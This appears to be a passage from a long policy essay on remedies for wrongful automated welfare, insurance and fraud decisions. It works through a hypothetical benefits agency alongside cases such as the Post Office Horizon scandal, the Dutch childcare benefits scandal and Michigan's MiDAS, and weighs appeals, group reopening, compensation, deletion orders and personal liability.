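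In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because few people could follow either.

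It also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austria could not keep a law that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

This is a sensible compromise. CK gets an explanation she can read, and a regulator or court can check whether it is true. The check matters because a company that gave a false account of its weighting could also give a false account of what would have changed the score. But the check happens only if somebody takes the company to a regulator or court. CK had a final judgment in her favour in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

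The kind of explanation the Court suggested is also more useful to a borrower than to Ruth. A borrower who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved can ask for a smaller loan. If the agency told Ruth that it would not have flagged her if her hours had changed only once, she could do nothing, because they had changed three times. She would do better with a letter explaining that the agency suspects she under-declared her hours between November and February, and that her shift rota would settle the matter. The agency could write this without revealing anything about its model.

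Ruth may not even be entitled to what CK won. That ruling covers decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it is uncertain whether hers does, because a reviewer spent four minutes on it. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation does not depend on whether a decision counts as automated under Article 22, but that right is not yet in force.

### Who has to prove it

Once Ruth has the reasons for the decision, somebody must prove whether they are right. If the agency presumes that a flag is correct until she disproves it, that presumption is wrong for 29,700 of the 37,700 people whose payments it stops.

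The UK Post Office case shows how much damage such an assumption can do. The state owns the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters run many of its branches. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them on the basis of Horizon's figures, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

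Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for records of Horizon's faults but did not get enough to prove that a fault had caused the shortfall. Lee Castleton was sued for about £26,000 and lost because he could not show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

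English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, according to the Ministry of Justice, section 69 of a 1984 act required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, the prosecution has had to prove that the software worked only if the defendant first shows that it may have been faulty.

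The presumption that a computer was working properly does not formally make a defendant prove her innocence, because the prosecution still has to prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt. But it does require her to produce the first evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters were the least able to get that evidence, because they could see only their own screens, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the error logs.

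It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, says that nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, as far as its author knows. The failure to disclose known faults probably did more harm. A strict rule like section 69 would not have helped much if the prosecution's witnesses had sworn that Horizon worked, though it would have made defence lawyers and judges more likely to ask them how they knew.

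Reform has been slow. In 2022 the Ministry of Justice said it had no plans to review the presumption (Cartlidge, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). Keir Starmer's government asked for evidence on it in January 2025 and proposed that any change should cover software-generated results, such as Horizon's accounts or automated fraud detection, but not text messages or breathalyser readings. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a redrafted version, which Lord Keen supported for the Conservatives (Parallel Parliament). The presumption was still in force then. Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer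 evidence*). Starmer's government has since left office, so the decision may fall to other ministers.

Even a complete repeal would not protect Ruth, because the proposals concern criminal trials and her agency's model was working as its designers intended when it flagged her. She needs a different rule, under which the agency may ask questions because of a flag but may never use the flag as evidence against her. The agency would then have to prove from payslips or an employer's records that she had under-declared her hours.

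### What appeal rates can show

American health insurance provides real figures to compare with the invented 5%. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the standard public insurance for older and disabled people, often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million of these requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. KFF also found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year and won about 44% of those appeals.

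| | Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Corrected, out of 29,700 | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agency | 5% | 100% | 1,485 | 28,215 |
| Medicare Advantage rates | 11.7% | 81.7% | 2,839 | 26,861 |
| Marketplace rates | 1% at most | 44% | 131 at most | 29,569 at least |

Ruth's agency would therefore leave at least 90% of its mistakes uncorrected at any of these rates.

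As with the aged-care reviews in Australia, the success rate on appeal is a poor guide to the refusals that weren't appealed, and some patients win only because their doctor sends a missing document. A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 13% of sampled refusals from 2019 were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate also held in 2023, about 416,000 refusals were wrong. Insurers reversed about 306,000 refusals on appeal, though not necessarily the same ones. Appeals may therefore have caught more than 11.7% of the real mistakes.

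In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors thought necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family say they paid around $150,000 for his care after the insurer stopped covering it.

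The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because patients win more than nine in ten of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win about 180. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. The low appeal rate is also worrying because an insurer would save money on unappealed refusals whether or not they were correct.

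UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. In 2024, a Senate subcommittee found from the company's own documents that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This does not show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the refusals were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims because Medicare law overrode them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. He also excused them from first completing Medicare's multi-level appeals process. This matters for people like Lokken because someone who needs care this week may die before an appeal is over. The judge did not decide whether the tool was inaccurate or how staff used it.

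### When an appeal cannot hear the evidence

A high success rate also requires an appeal body that can look at new facts. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the social security agency, SASSA, vetted applicants, who had to apply online.

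SASSA first checked applicants' names against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because nobody updated them regularly, so a person could be refused over a record of a job she no longer had. SASSA then ran an automated check of her bank account, which treated any money she received that month as income. If a neighbour sent her R700 to buy groceries, she would be over the R624 limit.

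She could appeal, also online, but the regulations did not let her submit any information that she had not given when she applied, so she could not explain the R700 or prove that the old job had ended. According to Twala, the organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 research report suggesting that out-of-date employment data led SASSA to reject 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people. The judgment records this figure as their argument, not as a finding. Appeals without new evidence could correct few such mistakes, however many there were.

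Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January 2025 that the online-only rule, the two automated checks, and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala also found that 10% to 15% of approved applicants went unpaid each month. He ordered SASSA to plan a remedy within four months and told the government to increase the grant and its income limit over time.

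The number of people the checks excluded is still disputed. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes this fall to the new online process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded many people even if the software had made no mistakes. Twala thought the government had kept the barriers to save money, which would make the exclusions a budget decision carried out partly by software.

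The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends an order like Twala's. The Treasury warned that obeying the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has extended it to March 2028. Someone wrongly refused the grant in the month of Twala's judgment has missed nearly two years of payments while the courts decide whether she should have been able to explain a bank deposit.

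### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents had to repay childcare benefits that many of them had been entitled to. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance, based on a family's expected income and childcare hours, and settled the difference later. The benefit could cover most of a low-income family's childcare costs, so it might exceed €10,000 a year.

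Officials demanded the whole amount back if a parent could not prove that she had paid her own small share. A mother who received €10,000 and had receipts for all but €300 of her contribution could owe the full €10,000. The tax authority believed the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed until October 2019. Appealing to a judge was therefore little help for most of the scandal. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which denied them an affordable repayment plan, and some parents lost their homes or marriages.

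Political pressure had made the tax authority harsher. In 2013 television reporters revealed that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies and childminders it suspected of fraud. The team could stop the benefits of every family that used a suspected agency. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Many of these families had a migrant background.

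From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to score benefit applications for risk. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, including by requesting lists of people from a particular country.

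The model therefore helped decide whom officials suspected, but officials and judges decided what happened to those people. The families in Eindhoven came under suspicion through a human investigation. If the authority had used the same biased model but asked the mother above to repay only the €300 she could not prove, the discrimination would still have been wrong, but few people would have been ruined. A fairer model with the old repayment rule would still have ruined families, though they would have been a more representative group.

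The national ombudsman investigated the Eindhoven case in 2017, found that the authority had treated parents badly and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, gave similar advice that year, but her managers ignored it. When parents asked for their files, some received pages almost entirely blacked out. A lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually made the story public.

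In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee reported an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and judges. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and formed another government.

Compensation has been slow and expensive. The government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim after a quick first check, cancelled many of their debts and let them claim more if they had lost more. It later added payments for their children. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and officials had recognised more than 40,000, bringing the fixed payments alone to more than €1.2 billion. The government had reserved €500 million in 2020, but estimates of the total had passed €5 billion by 2022 and kept rising. Parents who wanted their full losses assessed often waited years, partly because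 officials had to reconstruct decade-old events from incomplete files. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for the compensation in 2024, seven years after her advice, and the work was still unfinished in 2025.

### Correcting many cases at once

The ombudsman's 2017 report could have led the tax authority to examine everyone it had treated in the same way. Ruth's successful appeal could lead her agency to do the same. If reviewers cleared the usual 40% of the agency's 10,000 false flags on people with irregular shifts, about 6,000 would remain. The agency could reopen all of those files without waiting for anyone to complain.

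| Remedy | Who must act | Honest people restored, out of 29,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | Each claimant | 1,485 |
| Reopen cases like Ruth's | The agency | About 5,000 |
| Reopen every stopped payment | The agency | 24,750 |

The last two rows are based on staff spending up to an hour on each file. Reopening every stopped payment would cost at most £1.13 million, or about £46 for each person whose payment is restored. Another 4,950 honest people would still need to send in their own evidence, so the agency would have to keep individual appeals.

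An agency may refuse to reopen cases, as Australia's Department of Human Services did when it lost individual Robodebt appeals but kept billing everyone else. People can then ask an ombudsman to investigate for free, but most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy. They can also sue as a group, which spreads the legal costs, though these can still be large. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million, but about £46 million went to lawyers and litigation funders, leaving roughly £20,000 per claimant. The judge in their case also found that early versions of Horizon were not "remotely robust", which helped others overturn their convictions.

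Parliament eventually passed an act in 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Ministers accepted that this might also clear some people who had stolen, because hearing every appeal would have taken years. Group remedies also usually leave some people out. The act did not cover the about 100 subpostmasters prosecuted by the benefits department. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were moving slowly.

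### Fast money or the right amount

Paying everyone the same amount raises a similar problem. Suppose that assessing one person's losses takes three hours and costs £90. Ruth's agency would spend about £2.7 million deciding how to distribute £2.97 million, and twenty assessors working 1,500 hours a year would need three years. If it instead sent £100 to each of the 37,700 people whose payments it had stopped, every honest claimant would have the money within weeks. But £800,000 would go to people who had committed fraud, and somebody who had been evicted would get the same as somebody who had paid one late fee.

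The agency can avoid most of this by dealing with the urgent part first. It should restart Ruth's payments as soon as she raises a plausible doubt, and recover the money later if she was lying. It should then send £100 to everyone whose file it corrects, and assess only those who report much larger losses. If 3% of the 29,700 did so, the twenty assessors would finish in about five weeks.

The Dutch government offered a first payment of €30,000 to parents it had wrongly treated. The amount attracted many applicants who were not victims, and officials had to check all of them while the worst-affected parents waited. A smaller payment would probably have attracted fewer, but it would also have done less for a family that had lost its home. The government could have spared parents some of the delay by identifying victims from its own records before it invited applications, and by giving the benefit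 of the doubt to anyone whose file it had lost.

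## Which penalties reach institutions, and do they work?

Compensation makes up for some of Ruth's losses. Whether it also discourages the agency from repeating the mistake depends on how much the agency has to pay and who within it bears the cost. Other penalties fall on different people.

| Consequence | Who feels it | Example | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages or a fine | The institution and whoever funds it | Uber's fine for automatic suspensions | Uber has appealed |
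| An order to stop using or delete a system | The institution, sometimes the vendor | Rite Aid's facial recognition | Rite Aid had already stopped using it |
| Loss of contracts | The vendor | Fujitsu, which said in 2024 that it would stop bidding for most new UK government work | It kept its existing contracts |
| Discipline or personal liability | Managers | The findings against Robodebt officials | Some officials had already left |
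| Loss of office | Ministers | The Dutch government that resigned over childcare benefits | Its prime minister won the next election |

### A twentieth of the harm

With four-minute reviews, Ruth's agency wrongly stops 29,700 payments, which costs the people affected £2.97 million. If the 5% who win an appeal all also claim their £100, the agency pays £148,500, a twentieth of the total loss.

The longer review, in which staff spend up to an hour on the hardest files, would cost the agency an extra £710,000 but save it only £123,750 of this compensation.

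One answer is to multiply the damages. The usual formula, which the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out in 1998, divides the harm by the chance that whoever caused it will have to pay. For Ruth's agency, that means £100 / 0.05, or £2,000 for each successful claimant. Another is automatic repayment, in which the agency pays £100 to everyone it wronged, whether or not they claim.

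| Rule | Compensation with the four-minute review | Compensation with the longer review | Effect of the longer review on the agency's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of people get £100 | £148,500 | £24,750 | Loses £586,250 |
| 5% of people get £2,000 | £2,970,000 | £495,000 | Gains £1,765,000 |
| Everyone gets £100 | £2,970,000 | £495,000 | Gains £1,765,000 |

Multiplied damages give 1,485 people twenty times their loss and everyone else nothing. They also give the agency a reason to fight appeals harder. If publicity raised the share of affected people who claim successfully to 20%, the agency would owe £11.9 million, four times the harm it caused.

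Automatic repayment is fairer, but it relies on the agency to find its own mistakes, and each one it finds costs it £100. An outside auditor could instead estimate the number of mistakes by rechecking a random sample of stopped payments. If 79% of the sample had been stopped wrongly, the agency would pay £100 for 79% of all 37,700 stopped payments, or about £3 million, into a fund for claimants. It would owe the money even if it had not yet identified the claimants affected. The auditor should also measure missed fraud, because an agency that pays only for wrongly stopped payments can save money by stopping none.

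### When taxpayers pay

A fine on a company reduces its owners' profits, but when a public agency is fined, taxpayers cover it or the agency has less to spend on services. For £2.97 million, Ruth's agency could buy 99,000 hours of review, more than three times as many as the longer review needs.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality in childcare benefits. The fine moved money from one part of the state to another, and none of it went to the parents. The compensation scheme also used public money but paid the people harmed, which is a good reason to prefer damages to fines for public bodies. The GDPR and the EU AI Act both let each country decide whether to fine its public bodies.

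Governments can also make managers notice claimants' losses by changing how agencies count savings. If Ruth's agency had to subtract those losses from the savings it reports, the deputy director would have to defend a smaller number at budget time.

### How Michigan's MiDAS accused people

Michigan shows what can happen when an agency gains from its mistakes. Unemployment there peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's science policy programme, STPP (2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and punish fraud.

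The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the process as claimants alleged it:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of employers and other agencies, going back six years, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It also spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If she had reported no income for a week, it treated the report as false.
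3. It posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online account, without the reason for the suspicion. One question asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money".
4. If she chose an incriminating answer, or did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally committed fraud.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. It could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

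Someone who had received $2,400 could therefore owe $12,000 before interest. Robodebt created debts through similar averaging, but MiDAS also treated a mismatch or an unanswered form as evidence of intent.

Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts. They had 30 days to appeal, and most learned of the accusation too late. Patti Jo Cahoo found out in December 2015, when the agency refused her new claim. She then fell behind with her rent and lost her home. Meanwhile, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

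### How often MiDAS was wrong

The most quoted error rate, 93%, comes from Michigan's first review, in which staff rechecked 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, January 2017). The Sixth Circuit attributed the 93% figure to Michigan's Auditor General, who had instead reported that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal (Michigan Public, 2016).

The full review gave lower figures. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

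| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Investigators seem to have helped, although they may have received different kinds of cases. Even when they were involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong.

A person whose fraud finding is reversed may still owe money. The state said that in most reversals people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Results from an earlier stage of the same review cast doubt on that claim. In 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some of those overpayments may therefore have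 been as false as Robodebt's, and the state may have overstated how many people really owed money.

Only 4,955 cases, or about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals, close to the 5% in the invented example of Ruth's agency. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, 2017) and eventually refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

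### Damages under the state constitution

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He objected in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it admitted he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

Bauserman and others sued the agency for damages, arguing that it had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. The agency first argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that the six-month limit started when the agency took a person's money, so Bauserman had sued in time but another claimant, Karl Williams, had not.

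The state constitution's due process clause does not mention damages. The Michigan Supreme Court then held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied, because an ordinary benefits appeal could not make up for the way the agency had used MiDAS.

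The majority argued that a right without a remedy is only a voluntary obligation. Two dissenters answered that only the legislature may create a new way to claim money from the state. Their concern has some merit, because legislators have to find the money. But the second exception lets legislatures set up their own scheme, provided it protects the right as well as a lawsuit would. The US Supreme Court nearly eliminated claims of this kind under the federal constitution the same summer, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

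In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said that all of them would recover more than they had lost. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 (Dwyer, 2022), which excluded anyone who had lost money in the system's first 17 months. The 3,200 were only about 8% of the number who received refunds. The legislature had set aside the $20 million (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), so taxpayers bore the cost.

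### What changed in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, seven years before the settlement, so the settlement cannot have caused it to stop. A federal lawsuit that began in April 2015 may have contributed, along with press coverage and pressure from a member of Congress. The agency settled the federal case in 2017 by committing to reforms it had already made, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

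In 2017 the state also replaced the agency's leaders and barred fraud findings that no human had verified (WKAR, 2017). Further laws that December reduced the penalties and gave more people access to advocates (Associated Press, 2017). Lower penalties may protect people more reliably than human verification, given how often MiDAS's investigators were wrong.

Michigan kept using MiDAS until 9 November 2026, when a new system replaced it. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine work so that staff can focus more on complex claims. The agency's director, Julia Dale, said that the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system" (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). But the agency had decided to count an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and it could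 program a new system to do the same.

### Orders to stop or delete

A court or regulator can also stop an institution from using a system. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because the law violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further by ordering companies to delete models. The agency can seldom fine a company for a first unfair practice, but deletion takes away what the company gained from it. The best-known example is the FTC's December 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent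 customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and paid no fine. It had stopped using the system three years earlier, and it closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban ended. Any deterrent effect would therefore have been on other companies.

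The FTC used the remedy again in 2024, when it ordered the software company Avast to delete browsing data and algorithms derived from it. But under the Trump administration, the FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products. In December 2025 it cancelled an order that had stopped the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing reviews. The FTC said the order burdened innovation. The order had not required deletion, so its cancellation is only indirect evidence of whether the FTC will keep using the remedy. European regulators, by contrast, agreed in December 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

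Deletion makes the most sense when a company should never have had the data. At Ruth's agency, deletion could destroy evidence that claimants need, so a court should first order a sealed copy. Deletion would also have achieved little against MiDAS, because programmers could have written its rules again. An order to stop using such rules would have protected people better.

### Making a manager answer

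Claimants in Michigan also sued officials personally. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their due process claim continue, and did not accept the system's novelty as an excuse. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the same court held that the last two officials in the appeal, including the agency's former head, were immune. American officials are personally liable only if they violate clearly established law. The agency had sent notices to all four remaining claimants before it took their money, and no earlier case had clearly forbidden forms and appeals like the ones it used. The court did not decide whether the forms were lawful, and claims against two contractors were still pending.

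Britain has made it easier to hold senior bankers responsible. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of what she is responsible for. Regulators can penalise her if they show three things:

- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- She did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

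In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. They found that he had not made sure the supplier was ready to run the system. The deputy director at Ruth's agency could face a similar case if she accepted the vendor's accuracy figure without asking how many flags were false.

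The evidence on the British regime's effects is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms may not want to tell their regulator otherwise, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime. In July 2025 the government proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms.

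Better evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) compared bankers who married before and after new laws protected their wives' property from creditors. Banks whose managers married after the laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This suggests that personal liability can make managers more careful, but the finding may not apply to benefits officials, who do not risk losing their homes.

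### Punishment and silence

Sidney Dekker, who studies safety in fields such as aviation, argues that prosecuting people for mistakes teaches others to hide theirs. Blaming one person can also end an investigation before anyone has looked at the rest of the organisation. Jeffcott and colleagues found in 2006 that staff at British train companies were reluctant to report problems to their superiors because of a culture of blame.

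Finland's legislation on automated decisions illustrates the dilemma. The Finnish constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and a court can punish them. The government's bill would have required authorities to record who worked on each stage of a system, who approved the documents and who was responsible for testing. Parliament passed a somewhat less detailed version, which has been in force since May 2023. Clear duties help prevent the problem of many hands, but a tester who later discovers that she missed a fault may have to choose between reporting it and protecting herself.

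Without penalties, an institution may understand a fault and still gain from it. Claimants in Michigan alleged that managers knew most of the fraud findings were wrong and kept collecting the money. If the allegation is true, more reports from junior staff would have changed little.

The two approaches can work together if the institution always pays for the harm and individuals are punished only for serious misconduct. Since 2014, EU aviation rules have protected people who report safety problems, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Under similar rules at Ruth's agency, a clerk who noticed that the payslip reader was misplacing night shifts could report it without being punished, even if she had missed it for months, but a manager who hid her report could lose his job.

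The institution also needs a reason to report its own faults. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 people £100 each, and outsiders have a one in four chance of discovering it. If the institution reports the fault, it pays £100,000. If it stays silent and pays double when caught, its expected cost is £50,000. At those odds, concealing the fault costs more than reporting it only if the penalty is more than four times the harm.

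### How little direct evidence there is

Almost nobody has measured whether penalties make partly automated decisions more accurate. Cases like Michigan's cannot show whether they do, because lawsuits, publicity, audits and political pressure all came at about the same time, and there was no similar agency without any of these pressures to use as a comparison.

The closest good evidence is about publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied American workplace safety inspectors, who issued press releases about violations when the fines exceeded a cut-off. He compared cases just above and below the cut-off and found that a press release led other workplaces nearby to comply better. Inspectors would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. Publicity might also work on public agencies, and unlike a fine, it takes no money from their services. However,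 an automated system's false flags are harder to spot than a safety violation such as an unguarded machine.

In 2022, the UK's data protection regulator began a two-year trial of mostly reprimanding public bodies instead of fining them. Its review found that public bodies considered published reprimands an effective deterrent, mainly because they damaged reputations. The bodies would have had reason to say so, since the alternative was a fine.

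A government could get better evidence on whether penalties work by randomly choosing half of its benefits offices and telling them that an auditor will recheck a sample of their decisions, publish the error rate and charge them for the harm their errors cause. The auditor would recheck the same number of decisions at the other offices without publishing the results or charging the offices, then compare how many honest people each group had left without money.
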